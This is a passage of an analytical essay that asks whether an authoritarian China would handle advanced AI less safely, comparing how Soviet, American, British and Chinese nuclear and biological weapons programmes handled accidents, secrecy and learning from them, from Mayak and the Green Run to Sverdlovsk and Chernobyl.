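The claim about official appetite for risk relies heavily on what people in the industry say, and entrepreneurs may praise their government's boldness because they want its funding. Drexel's example of He Jiankui, the scientist who announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, is also ambiguous. Chinese oversight failed to stop him, but a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years, so the case looks more like weak supervision than government willingness to take the risk.

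Kelley said in 2023 that relatively few people in China were warning about AI and that their influence was unclear. That view has become harder to maintain. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the emergence of the China AI Safety and Development Association as a pivotal moment for the country's governance of advanced AI, but also describes the association as facing substantial challenges at home. The association shows that prominent Chinese experts care about AI safety, but it is unclear whether the leadership will accept delays on their advice.

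#### Forced-pace campaigns

The Great Leap Forward supports a narrower claim than the one CNAS draws from it. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued it. Mao was a personalist dictator by Way and Weeks's measure, so the resulting famine is strong evidence about what can happen when nobody can stop one man. It is weaker evidence about Chinese governments in general, unless Xi's colleagues now have as little power to stop him as Mao's had.

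A list of disasters also leaves out the campaigns that worked. According to the Carnegie Endowment, state-led development of 5G mobile networks helped Huawei and ZTE advance significantly and encouraged the government to try a similar approach with AI. CNAS's examples do not show whether forced-pace campaigns are unusually dangerous in China, because that would require counting all of them, including the successes, and comparing them with hurried projects elsewhere.

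According to the same Carnegie account, Chinese leaders at the time of the 2030 target thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation, so the target wasn't originally a plan to build superintelligence either. The more recent campaign is better evidence for CNAS's argument. The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* reports a government plan for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Local officials with targets like these may install unreliable systems in hospitals and power stations, which would be a serious danger but a different one from losing control of the most advanced AI. CNAS's definition of catastrophe covers both, since it includes any event with large losses that the state cannot manage at first.

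#### Public optimism

Public optimism is the weakest step in the argument. In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024). About 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% thought the harms could be greater. Corvino and Li compare this with a 2022 Ipsos poll in which 78% of Chinese respondents but 35% of Americans thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks.

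But about 85% of the students also wanted the government to regulate AI. Similarly, most people who think air travel does more good than harm still want aircraft inspected. Students at two elite universities do not represent China as a whole, but their answers show that optimism about a technology is weak evidence that people oppose precautions.

The optimism may partly result from government policy. The New York Times reports that censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving technology, and that officials may be silencing pessimists. It also reports that some Chinese people trust AI more because the state signals that it manages the technology strictly. People may therefore be optimistic because they haven't heard about the dangers or because they think somebody is dealing with them, and a poll cannot distinguish between the two. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* doubts that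 "enthusiasm" is the right word, and describes Chinese behaviour as a response learned through repeated upheaval.

Public optimism in China removes one possible source of pressure for caution, but that pressure would be weaker there than in a democracy anyway, because the public does not choose the government. Kelley says that optimism alone does not necessarily make China more dangerous, and that she worries about what causes it.

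#### Compared with whom?

CNAS gives no probability for a catastrophe in China or in the United States, so "outsized" is a judgement. The comparison also depends on how advanced each country's systems are. Suppose an advanced American system has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe despite careful testing, and a weaker Chinese system would have a 1% chance with the same testing. If careless work tripled the Chinese risk to 3%, it would still be below the American risk. If China then built a system as advanced as the American one and stayed just as careless, its risk would rise to 12%.

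Drexel recommends monitoring dangerous work in Chinese laboratories and limiting China's access to the most dangerous capabilities, partly through restrictions on chips. On these numbers, keeping Chinese systems weaker would reduce the danger from China, as long as the restrictions did not make its developers more careless. But CNAS's strongest evidence for that carelessness is the record of accidents and how governments handled them. The Soviet and American weapons programmes left a much longer record of both than AI has.

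## Accidents in nuclear production and testing

The more plutonium a country makes, the more chances it has for an accident. By most estimates the Soviet Union made about 145 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, the United States about 100, and Britain and China roughly 3 each. A simple count of accidents could therefore make Britain and China look far more careful than either superpower, even if they ran their plants badly.

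Hanford, the first large American plutonium plant, started up in Washington state in 1944. Mayak, its Soviet counterpart in the southern Urals, started up in 1948. Radiation limits were looser everywhere in those years than later, so it is fairer to compare Mayak in 1950 with Hanford in the 1940s than with Hanford in 1960.

Differences in how many accidents became public are harder to adjust for. American accidents came out through lawsuits, congressional hearings and documents that activists forced the government to release. Most Soviet accidents stayed secret until about 1990, and China has opened few of its files. Missing records usually make a secretive government look safer than it was, so where the Soviet record looks worse than the American one, the true gap is probably at least as wide. For the same reason, a lack of recorded accidents in China is very weak evidence that its program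 was safe.

Doses below are in grays (Gy), which measure the radiation energy the body absorbs, or in sieverts (Sv), which adjust for how much harm each type of radiation does. For gamma rays the two figures are the same. A dose of about 4 Gy received all at once kills roughly half of untreated people. Most countries now limit workers to an average of 0.02 Sv a year.

### Workers at Mayak

*Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) dates the start of Mayak's first reactor to June 1948. The plant was producing weapons-grade plutonium by August 1949, the month of the first Soviet nuclear test.

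*Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* puts the average radiation dose of Mayak's workers at about 0.2 Gy a year or higher until 1953, which is ten times today's limit. From about 1950, American rules allowed a worker at most 0.3 rem a week, or roughly 0.15 Sv a year, so the average Mayak worker received more than the American maximum. Mayak's workers also had no respirators until 1958, though some breathed air containing plutonium dust.

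*Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* follows 22,377 Mayak workers, whose total gamma doses averaged 0.43 Gy. Forty-three of them developed acute radiation sickness. According to *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, average doses at Mayak were higher than those of the Japanese atomic bomb survivors in the main long-term study, and substantially higher than at Hanford. *Beyond Two-Stage Models for Lung Carcinogenesis in the Mayak Workers* reports that 895 workers in a larger group of 25,757 had died of lung cancer by the end of 2008. Many of them smoked, so plutonium did not cause all the deaths.

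*Correction of confidence intervals* attributes the doses to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. That explains the exposure to plutonium dust better than the exposure to gamma rays. From the plant's first days, workers wore film badges that recorded their gamma doses, but Mayak began to monitor plutonium inside their bodies only in the 1960s, according to *Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers*. Managers could see from the badges how large the gamma doses were, and they kept up production anyway. The Soviet Union had also adopted general health rules for the work in 1948. The gamma doses therefore seem to have resulted mainly from the leadership's desire for plutonium quickly, and only partly from a lack of knowledge.

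Doses fell gradually after 1953. In the plant's most recent decades the average has been no more than 0.005 Gy a year.

### Mayak's neighbours

Mayak at first poured much of its liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from, fished in and used to water their cattle. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure* gives the total volume as 76 million cubic metres. Standring and colleagues put the radioactivity at more than 100 petabecquerels (PBq; 1 PBq is 10¹⁵ atomic decays a second). Nearly all of it went into the river between December 1949 and November 1951.

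About 23,500 people lived in 41 villages downstream. Officials began banning use of the river in 1951 and later dug wells and built dams. Between 1953 and about 1960 they moved some 7,500 people from 20 settlements, where average doses ranged from 0.035 to 1.7 Sv. By then the villagers had received most of their dose. A later study of deaths among nearly 30,000 residents attributed about 2.5% of solid cancer deaths and more than half of leukaemia deaths to the radiation.

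Mayak stopped most of the dumping by diverting some waste to Lake Karachay, a small lake on the site, and storing the most radioactive liquid in cooled underground tanks. The cooling in one tank failed, the contents dried out, and on 29 September 1957 the tank exploded.

The explosion released about 740 PBq. About 90% of that fell close by, and the wind carried the rest into a strip some 300 km long, where about 270,000 people lived. Standring and colleagues report that officials evacuated about 10,200 people at different times. The 1,054 residents of the three nearest villages received the highest doses, an average of 0.57 Sv to the bone marrow. Officials did not move some of the others for more than a year. Popular accounts often put deaths from radiation sickness at 200 or more, but Russian official accounts report no deaths from the blast itself, and nobody has documented the higher figure.

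A third release came from Lake Karachay in the spring of 1967, when its edges dried out and the wind blew radioactive dust over an area with 41,500 inhabitants. This release was much smaller, and the 4,800 people living closest received an average external dose of 0.013 Sv. Workers partly filled in the lake afterwards, but Mayak was still putting about 24 PBq of waste into it in 1996, five years after the Soviet Union ended, so dictatorship alone does not explain the dumping.

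### Hanford and the Green Run

Hanford stored its most radioactive liquid in underground tanks from the beginning, and many of these later leaked into the soil. Hanford's worst releases went into the air. When workers dissolved used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, the fuel gave off iodine-131, which falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. Half of the iodine decays every eight days, so storing the fuel for a few months before dissolving it removes nearly all of it. Hanford did not wait that long during and just after the war, and it released nearly 700,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1947.

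By 1949 the plant had become more careful and commonly let fuel cool for 90 to 100 days. But on the night of 2 December that year, in an operation known as the Green Run, workers deliberately dissolved fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days, with the exhaust-cleaning equipment switched off. Such fuel holds at least 600 times as much iodine-131 as fuel cooled for 90 days. The air force wanted a radioactive cloud to practise on because it hoped to detect Soviet plutonium plants from their exhaust. About 8,000 curies of iodine-131 drifted over Washington and Oregon.

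The public, including the people underneath the release, learned of it only after the Department of Energy gave activists 19,000 pages of documents in February 1986, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which later investigated the release for the US government. Ignorance is a poor excuse here too. The chapter on intentional releases in ACHRE's *Human Radiation Experiments* concludes that the people responsible understood at the time that they had a duty to limit risk, and that they had existing guidelines for judging it.

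According to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), the committee thought the radiation had probably done less damage than the initial secrecy and the later failure to deal honestly with the public. A separate study of 3,440 people who had lived near Hanford as children found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease. Their doses averaged about 0.17 Gy to the thyroid, whereas many of the Techa villagers received several times as much to the whole body. Both governments knowingly exposed people living nearby and kept quiet about it, but the Soviet government exposed them to much more radiation.

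### The Windscale fire

Eleven days after the Mayak explosion, one of the two British plutonium reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, caught fire. Britain had built them in a hurry because the United States had ended its wartime nuclear cooperation in 1946 and British ministers wanted their own bomb by 1952. By the mid-1950s, ministers also wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international test ban could stop them. To increase the reactors' output, staff made changes that the designers had not planned for, trimming the cooling fins on the fuel cans and loading the core with cartridges for making tritium, a hydrogen-bomb ingredient.

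The core was filled with graphite, which stores energy when neutrons strike it, so operators had to heat it from time to time to release that energy safely. In October 1957 they heated it a second time because readings from too few instruments, in the wrong places, led them to think the first attempt had not worked. Fuel caught fire, and staff put the fire out with water, knowing it might cause an explosion.

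The reactors' chimneys had filters at their tops only because the physicist John Cockcroft insisted on them when construction was well under way. Colleagues called them Cockcroft's Folly. The filters trapped much of the radioactive dust, though little of the iodine. A British estimate published in 1988 put the eventual toll at about 100 cancer deaths, but studies of local cancer rates have not detected an increase.

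Newspapers reported the fire within a day or so, and the government soon banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the full inquiry report secret, partly because he was trying to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States. But Britain never restarted either reactor, which was an expensive precaution, and a 1959 law set up an inspectorate to license civilian reactors. Britain's democratic government had rushed because it was behind in a race, so haste in the Soviet programme was not necessarily a result of authoritarian rule.

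### Fallout from tests

The worst US nuclear testing accident was Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, the equivalent of 6 million tonnes of TNT. The bomb yielded 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute little.

The error in physics was an honest mistake, but the commanders also took a risk with the weather. They went ahead even though forecasters had told them the night before that some winds were turning towards inhabited islands. The Americans had evacuated the people of Rongelap atoll in 1946, before testing bombs hundreds of times smaller, but did not evacuate them in 1954.

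Fallout reached 64 people on Rongelap, who received about 1.75 Gy before American ships took them off two days later. Another 18 Rongelap people on a nearby atoll received about 0.7 Gy, 28 American servicemen on Rongerik received about 0.8 Gy, and 157 people on Utirik received about 0.14 Gy. Fallout also fell on 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was outside the declared danger zone, and one of them died that September. Many Rongelap children later developed thyroid tumours, and one, a year old at the time of the test, died of leukaemia in 1972. American government scientists estimated in 2010 that all the Pacific tests together would cause about 170 extra cancers among some 25,000 Marshall Islanders.

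The Japanese press made the accident famous within about two weeks, which left the US government little chance to hide it. Two years later, the Atomic Energy Commission published a medical report, *Some Effects of Ionizing Radiation on Human Beings* (Cronkite, Bond and Dunham 1956). The islanders lived under American administration but could not vote in American elections, so they are an example of how little elections do for people who cannot vote in them.

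The right to vote did not protect all Americans from fallout, either. The US government exploded about 100 nuclear bombs in the open air in Nevada, and the National Cancer Institute estimated in 1997 that their iodine-131 would cause between 10,000 and 75,000 extra thyroid cancers among Americans, most of them treatable. The Atomic Energy Commission warned makers of photographic film about the fallout because it fogged their film, but did not warn families whose children drank contaminated milk.

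#### The largest Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union did not evacuate nearby villages before its first test, in August 1949. In August 1953, after physicists warned of heavy fallout from a much more powerful device, the army trucked thousands of villagers away shortly before the explosion. The Soviet government took more care to evacuate nearby residents in 1953 than the American government did in 1954.

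The best-known example of Soviet restraint is the largest nuclear bomb ever detonated, which the air force dropped over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya on 30 October 1961. Its designers had planned for 100 megatons, but they replaced uranium in the final stage with lead. This cut the yield to about 50 megatons and cut the fallout by much more, because most long-lived fallout comes from splitting uranium. Fission supplied only about 3% of the energy, or 1.5 megatons, compared with about 10 of the 15 megatons in the American Castle Bravo test. Bravo also went off near the ground and sucked up tonnes of pulverised coral, while the Soviet bomb went off 4 km up. The Soviet bomb therefore left less local fallout than Bravo, despite having more than three times the yield.

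Reducing the bomb's yield to 50 megatons meets the definition of a safety precaution, since the Soviet Union gave up yield to get a safer test. But it gave up little that it needed. The bomb was too heavy to be a practical weapon, 50 megatons was already more than three times the yield of anything the Americans had tested, and the bomber crew would probably not have survived a test at full yield. The test also came two months after the Soviet Union had ended a pause in testing of nearly three years. The reduction shows that Soviet leaders would accept a precaution that required little sacrifice against a danger their own physicists had explained to them.

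#### A live warhead over China

On 27 October 1966 China launched a missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead about 900 km across its own territory, from a base in the Gobi desert to the Lop Nur test site in Xinjiang. Foreign experts had doubted that China could deliver a bomb by missile, and the test proved that it could. An early failure could have dropped the warhead on Chinese towns or a railway. The first missile of this family had crashed in 1962, about a minute after launch.

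The Chinese government took some precautions. Engineers first flew the missile without nuclear material, and they fitted a device to destroy it if it strayed. Later Chinese accounts say officials moved people out from under part of the flight path. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the programme, went to the launch site. But Mao, whom Way and Weeks count as a personalist ruler, still accepted a danger that he could have avoided by flying the missile with a dummy warhead and testing the bomb separately.

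Like China, the Soviet Union fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over its own territory, in 1956. The United States fired one from a submarine in 1962, but over the open Pacific. This is only slight evidence that democracies are more careful, because the United States had a missile submarine and convenient access to open ocean, and China had neither. China announced its success on the day of its test and reported no harm, but nobody outside the country has been able to check.

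### Accidental chain reactions

If too much plutonium or enriched uranium collects in one place, it can start a nuclear chain reaction by itself. There is no large explosion, but anyone within a few metres may get a fatal dose. McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000), in *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, a joint American and Russian project published by the Los Alamos laboratory, describe 60 such accidents. They separate those in process plants, where a chain reaction was never supposed to happen, from those in reactors and experiments, where scientists were deliberately working close to one. Their case descriptions give these totals:

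| Country | Process plants | Deaths | Reactors and experiments | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | 13 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| United States | 7 | 2 | 26 | 5 |
| Britain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Canada, France, Belgium, Yugoslavia, Argentina | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

McLaughlin and colleagues list 33 accidents in the United States and 19 in the Soviet Union and Russia. Of these, 7 of the American accidents and 13 of the Soviet and Russian ones happened at process plants. The process-plant figures are the better comparison, because the number of experimental accidents depends partly on how many experiments a country ran, and because McLaughlin and colleagues believe their list is complete only for process accidents.

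Twelve of the 13 Russian process accidents happened between 1953 and 1978, under Soviet rule. The Soviet Union had about 8 accidents per 100 tonnes of plutonium it made for weapons, and the United States had about 7, which is hardly a difference. This comparison is crude because more than half of the accidents involved uranium. It probably also makes the Soviet record look better than it was, because the Soviet Union made much of its plutonium after accidents had become rare.

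#### What caused them

The main physical problem was the shape of the vessels. Neutrons escape easily from a long, thin vessel, so the chain reaction dies out, but in a wide one they hit more atoms and can keep the reaction going. Before their first accident, Soviet plants used wide vessels almost everywhere to maximise production.

The March 1953 accident at Mayak shows how few safeguards there were against an accidental nuclear chain reaction. The rules limited each vessel to 500 grams of plutonium. Two operators ignored the limit and planned to put 624 grams in one vessel, not knowing that somebody had already added 5 litres of solution without recording it. The vessel ended up with about 842 grams, when about 825 was enough to start a chain reaction. The solution foamed and grew hot. Neither man had been trained to deal with this danger, so they carried on with the shift and reported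 nothing. One fell ill two days later and lost both legs.

In early 1957 Mayak replaced the regular scrubbing of some vessels with a quick acid rinse, partly to save time. Two months later enough uranium had built up in one of them to start a chain reaction, and the radiation killed an operator. The plant then set up an experiment to measure how much material was safe. In January 1958 the experimenters got tired of draining a tank slowly, as their procedure required, and picked it up to pour it out. Their bodies reflected neutrons back into the liquid, which started another chain reaction, and three of them died within a week.

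In December 1968 a Mayak shift supervisor tricked a radiation officer into leaving, went back alone into the room where a chain reaction had occurred, and set off another. He died about a month later. This accident fits McLaughlin and colleagues' description of at least one fatal accident, which they attribute to a supervisor too anxious to fix a problem before management discovered it.

Workers in democracies made similar mistakes. At Wood River Junction in Rhode Island in 1964, an operator poured a correctly labelled bottle of concentrated uranium into the wrong tank and died two days later. Its regulator had not visited in the 131 days since the plant opened. At Tokaimura in Japan in 1999, three men mixed uranium in steel buckets and poured nearly seven batches into a vessel limited to one. Two of them died. The company had been under pressure to work faster, and its licence described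 such an accident as not credible.

McLaughlin and colleagues found that no process accident came from equipment failure alone and that management was partly responsible for all of them. In both superpowers the rate rose to about one a year around 1960 and then fell by a factor of ten. By 1968 Soviet plants had replaced more than 95% of their wide vessels, even though the safer shapes cost more and slowed production. An authoritarian government did take a real precaution in this case, though after several deaths. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last American accident to 1978 and the last reported anywhere to 1999, and credits shared standards, better design and closer oversight for the decline.

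#### China's missing entry

The review lists no accidents in China, but it claims to be complete only for Russia, the United States, Britain and Japan. The lack of listed accidents could be due to good safety practices, a small nuclear programme or unreleased records.

The Soviet record shows that few reported accidents may not mean few accidents. The 1967 and 1989 editions of the review listed only one Soviet case, which turned out not to be a criticality accident. The 2000 edition added 19 Russian accidents. A comparison of the two superpowers based on the 1989 edition would have made Soviet plants look much safer than they were.

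### Harm and disclosure

The public learned of these events after delays that ranged from hours to about 40 years, and the delay was not always short in a democracy. The American government kept the Green Run secret for 36 years, and the Soviet government took 32 years to admit the tank explosion.

| Programme | Event | Known harm | When the public learned of it | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
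| Soviet Union | High doses to Mayak workers, 1948–53 | Average of 0.2 Gy a year or more | About 1990 | Doses fell gradually from 1953 |
| Soviet Union | Waste in the Techa, 1949–56 | 7,500 people moved; extra cancers, especially leukaemia | About 1990 | Dams and wells; waste sent to a lake and tanks |
| Soviet Union | Mayak tank explosion, 1957 | 270,000 people in the affected area; 10,200 moved | 1976, from an exiled scientist; officially in 1989 | Limits on farming, fishing and drinking water |
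| Soviet Union | 50-megaton test, 1961 | Little local fallout for its size | Announced in advance | No larger test; partial test ban in 1963 |
| Soviet Union | Process-plant chain reactions, 1953–78 | 5 deaths | 1990s | Safer vessels almost everywhere by 1968 |
| United States | Green Run at Hanford, 1949 | No thyroid effect found in a study of Hanford's releases | 1986 | Dose studies and a federal inquiry |
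| United States | Castle Bravo, 1954 | 239 islanders, 28 servicemen and 23 fishermen exposed; at least one later death from leukaemia | Within about two weeks | Larger danger zone; protests that helped bring the 1963 ban |
| Britain | Windscale fire, 1957 | Estimated 100 deaths, not detected in cancer rates | Within about a day; full report in 1988 | Both reactors closed; licensing law in 1959 |
| China | Live warhead on a missile, 1966 | None reported, and no outside check | The same day | No known repeat |

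## Secrecy and learning from accidents

A plant's operators can learn from an accident even if the public never hears about it. Soviet plutonium plants had replaced nearly all of their dangerous vessels by 1968, when their accidents were still secret. Safety depends more on whether the news reaches everyone else who could make the same mistake than on whether it reaches the public.

### How bad news gets lost

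In an authoritarian state, people at several levels may have reasons to hide a safety problem. Suppose a valve sticks at a state chemical plant. The operator expects his bosses to punish him, so he writes in the log that the valve works. His foreman suspects the truth but signs the log, because a stoppage would cost the shift its bonus. The director tells the ministry that he has met his target. The ministry treats accidents as state secrets, so the managers of nine other plants with the same valve hear nothing. Years later one of those valves sticks and a tank bursts. The investigators have never heard of the earlier case, so they blame that plant's operator, which gives other operators another reason to keep quiet.

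If a warning about a fault has to pass through five people, and each passes it on 70% of the time, it reaches the top about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). An inspector or journalist who finds half of these faults and reports them directly would raise that to about 58%.

Suppose each of the ten plants has a 2% chance a year of an accident caused by the valve. Over 20 years they should expect 10 × 20 × 0.02 = 4 accidents. If the first accident led all ten plants to replace the valve, there would be at most one.

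The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a similar problem that rulers face, which he called the dictator's dilemma. The more a ruler frightens people, the less he can trust what they tell him, because both his friends and his enemies praise him. Wintrobe was writing about political support, which is harder to check than the condition of equipment. A ruler can send an engineer to inspect a valve, but he needs a reason to do so, and the engineer may also be afraid to report a fault.

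*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could make this problem worse, though some people expected AI to solve it by letting rulers learn from data instead of from nervous officials. Frightened officials and citizens produce misleading data, an AI system trained on it repeats the errors, and few people dare to point them out.

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, calls these arguments "plausibility claims" and points to a test by Eddie Yang. Yang used 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a model that a Chinese company used to score the political sensitivity of posts. People had censored themselves for so long that the model could learn little from their posts about what they might say in a crisis. Adding more Weibo posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from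 Twitter, which China's censors did not control, improved the model's accuracy significantly.

Yang's test of censorship suggests that a secretive state can make up for some of its ignorance by studying more open countries, though the test didn't look at accidents. Chinese engineers can read American accident reports even if nobody publishes the Chinese ones, but those reports won't cover faults that exist only in Chinese machines.

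### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of biological weapons, opened for signature in April 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines but also worked on weapons. Some estimates put the whole programme's staff as high as 60,000 at its peak in the 1980s.

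Many people in the programme believed that the Americans were cheating too. Kanatjan Alibekov, who became Biopreparat's first deputy chief and later moved to the United States as Ken Alibek, has said that he believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991. He found that they had abandoned their programme long before. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted him to report the opposite. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has argued that American intelligence encouraged the mistake by using double agents to feed the Soviet Union false reports of a hidden American programme. The Soviet Union was therefore racing against a rival that had already stopped, and hardly anyone who knew about the Soviet programme could find that out.

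#### Smallpox in Aralsk

In the summer of 1971, before the treaty, smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. It infected ten people and killed three. Health workers contained it quickly by isolating hundreds of people and vaccinating nearly 50,000 in about two weeks. But the Soviet government did not report it to the World Health Organization, which was then trying to eradicate the disease.

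The first patient was a young scientist on a research ship that had sailed near Vozrozhdeniya, an island where the army tested biological weapons. The official Soviet inquiry concluded that she had caught smallpox ashore at a port on the ship's route, but she later told researchers that she had never left the ship. Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, said in 2001 that a weapons test had caused the outbreak, and an analysis published by the Monterey Institute in 2002 supported him. Other specialists thought that a traveller could have brought the disease from Afghanistan, where it was still circulating. The army's test records might settle the question, but Russia has not released them.

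#### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The evidence is much stronger for the largest known accident in the programme. In April 1979 people began to die of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals with a military microbiology facility. Alibekov told PBS Frontline that workers there had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system, and that they soon noticed the mistake, but spores had already escaped. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not explain what had happened even to the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known.

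*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) concludes that the spores escaped on 2 April. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April, but doctors did not have laboratory confirmation of anthrax until 11 April. By the end of that day at least 21 people had died, according to the paper's list of cases. If the facility had told doctors about the leak on the day it happened, they would have known about the anthrax nine days earlier.

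The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Officials burned uninspected meat at checkpoints, police shot stray dogs, and fire crews washed buildings and trees. Health workers also took useful measures, including giving antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinating about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible.

The KGB confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson and colleagues had to reconstruct the outbreak when they visited in 1992 and 1993. They used gravestones, interviews with relatives, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and a government list of people whose families had received compensation. They identified 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived.

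They then mapped where 66 of these 77 patients had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April. Sixty had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running south from the military facility. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reservist classes that began on 2 April at a base in the strip. According to weather records, 2 April was the only day between the start of the classes and the first illness when the wind blew along the strip. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away.

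In 1988 Soviet doctors told American scientists that 64 people had died. This was nearly the right number, but the Soviet account gave the wrong cause. The National Security Archive recounts that Meselson had doubted early American claims of an accident, partly because they relied on second-hand reports. After the 1988 meetings, he and several colleagues found the Soviet explanation, contaminated meat, plausible, though they wanted more evidence.

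After the leak, by Alibek's account, the army moved anthrax production from Sverdlovsk to a more remote site in Kazakhstan, where it built a larger plant. This put fewer people in the path of another leak but increased the amount of dangerous work. The leadership could not invite outside experts to review the accident without admitting that it had broken the treaty.

### Why the American programme ended

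The American biological weapons programme also operated in secret and exposed people without their consent. In 1977 the army told the Senate that it had carried out 239 open-air tests between 1949 and 1969. Many used live microbes that the army considered harmless, and some took place in or near cities. In September 1950 a navy ship sprayed bacteria over San Francisco. Soon afterwards, doctors at a hospital there found 11 patients infected with one of the species used, and one patient died. The army denied that its test was responsible, and a court later rejected a claim by the patient's family.

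The Americans kept a careful record of laboratory accidents. Fort Detrick, the programme's main research site in Maryland, recorded 456 infections among its workers between 1943 and 1969, three of them fatal. Its safety director, Arnold Wedum, studied how workers became infected and helped develop equipment and methods to prevent infections. From 1955 his staff discussed laboratory safety at regular conferences, which later opened to civilian institutions. Much of modern laboratory safety grew out of this work. A secret military programme could therefore share its safety lessons without publishing its weapons research.

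In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died or had to be killed near Dugway, an army test site in Utah, after an aircraft sprayed a nerve agent. Nerve agents are chemical weapons, but the army also ran a biological weapons programme, and the attempts to deny responsibility made both programmes look bad. Journalists and members of Congress began asking questions. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the biological weapons programme and ordered its stockpile destroyed.

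Public pressure was only one of his reasons. His advisers thought biological weapons were unreliable and added little to the American nuclear arsenal, and they worried that developing them would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. Since the United States gave up weapons it did not much want, its decision is only modest evidence of democratic caution. But newspapers reported the sheep deaths within days, while no Russian president publicly blamed the military for the deaths in Sverdlovsk until 13 years after they happened.

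### The warnings before Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 had a fault in its emergency shutdown system that could increase the reactor's power when an operator tried to stop it. Operators shut down a reactor by lowering control rods, which absorb neutrons, into its core. In this Soviet design, called the RBMK, a length of graphite hung below each rod. If a rod started from its highest position, the graphite displaced water as it moved down and briefly strengthened the chain reaction near the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

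*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes several warnings before the 1986 disaster. In 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant, the first with Chernobyl's type of reactor, the RBMK, indicated that a local surge in the chain reaction could damage the core. In 1982 fuel failed in another reactor at Chernobyl. In 1983 staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered a fault in the control rods. On the night of the disaster, operators running a test had raised almost all the rods, and lowering them was probably a decisive factor in the explosion.

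The IAEA's advisers found that Chernobyl's staff did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident, and blame poor communication between the organisations that ran the plants. The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that made nuclear weapons, while Chernobyl belonged to the power ministry. Popular accounts often say instead that the state deliberately withheld the lessons of the accident. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record* quotes a book that says the country had at least 13 serious power-reactor accidents before Chernobyl and kept them secret even from managers and operators.

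That division may explain why the Soviet Union learned from its accidental chain reactions but not from Leningrad. One secretive ministry ran the plants that handled plutonium and enriched uranium, so it could require new vessels at all of them. News of a reactor fault had to reach another ministry, where fewer people were entitled to know about it.

Secrecy does not explain the failure after Ignalina, because the warning reached the plants. The chief engineering organisation told every plant with an RBMK that it intended to restrict how far operators could raise the rods. But it never imposed the limit, and no regulator was strong enough to make anyone act on the warning. The matter was apparently forgotten.

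The Soviet government then hid the fault from the rest of the world. In August 1986 its experts went to Vienna and blamed the disaster almost entirely on the operators. They did not mention the rods, although Soviet investigators had identified some of the design's defects by early June. The IAEA's advisers accepted the explanation at first, but in 1992 they withdrew much of the criticism of the operators. Some of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rule.

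Yet the Soviet Union also started to repair its other RBMK reactors while it was concealing the fault from other countries. According to Soviet officials, engineers replaced the control rods, cut the time to insert them from 18 to 12 seconds, and added a separate system that could act within 2.5 seconds. The leadership could not ignore the fault after the disaster spread radioactive dust across Europe.

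American nuclear companies had missed a similar warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor warned his colleagues that this could happen again, but the warning did not reach the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a valve stuck open there, the operators made much the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

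Within months of the Three Mile Island accident, American power companies set up an institute to collect reports of faults and send them to every plant, and regulators required changes to training and control rooms. The IAEA's advisers note that the Soviet Union did not act on the accident's lessons, although they were public. A state that hides its own accidents can learn from other countries' accidents only if its officials admit that the lessons apply to them.

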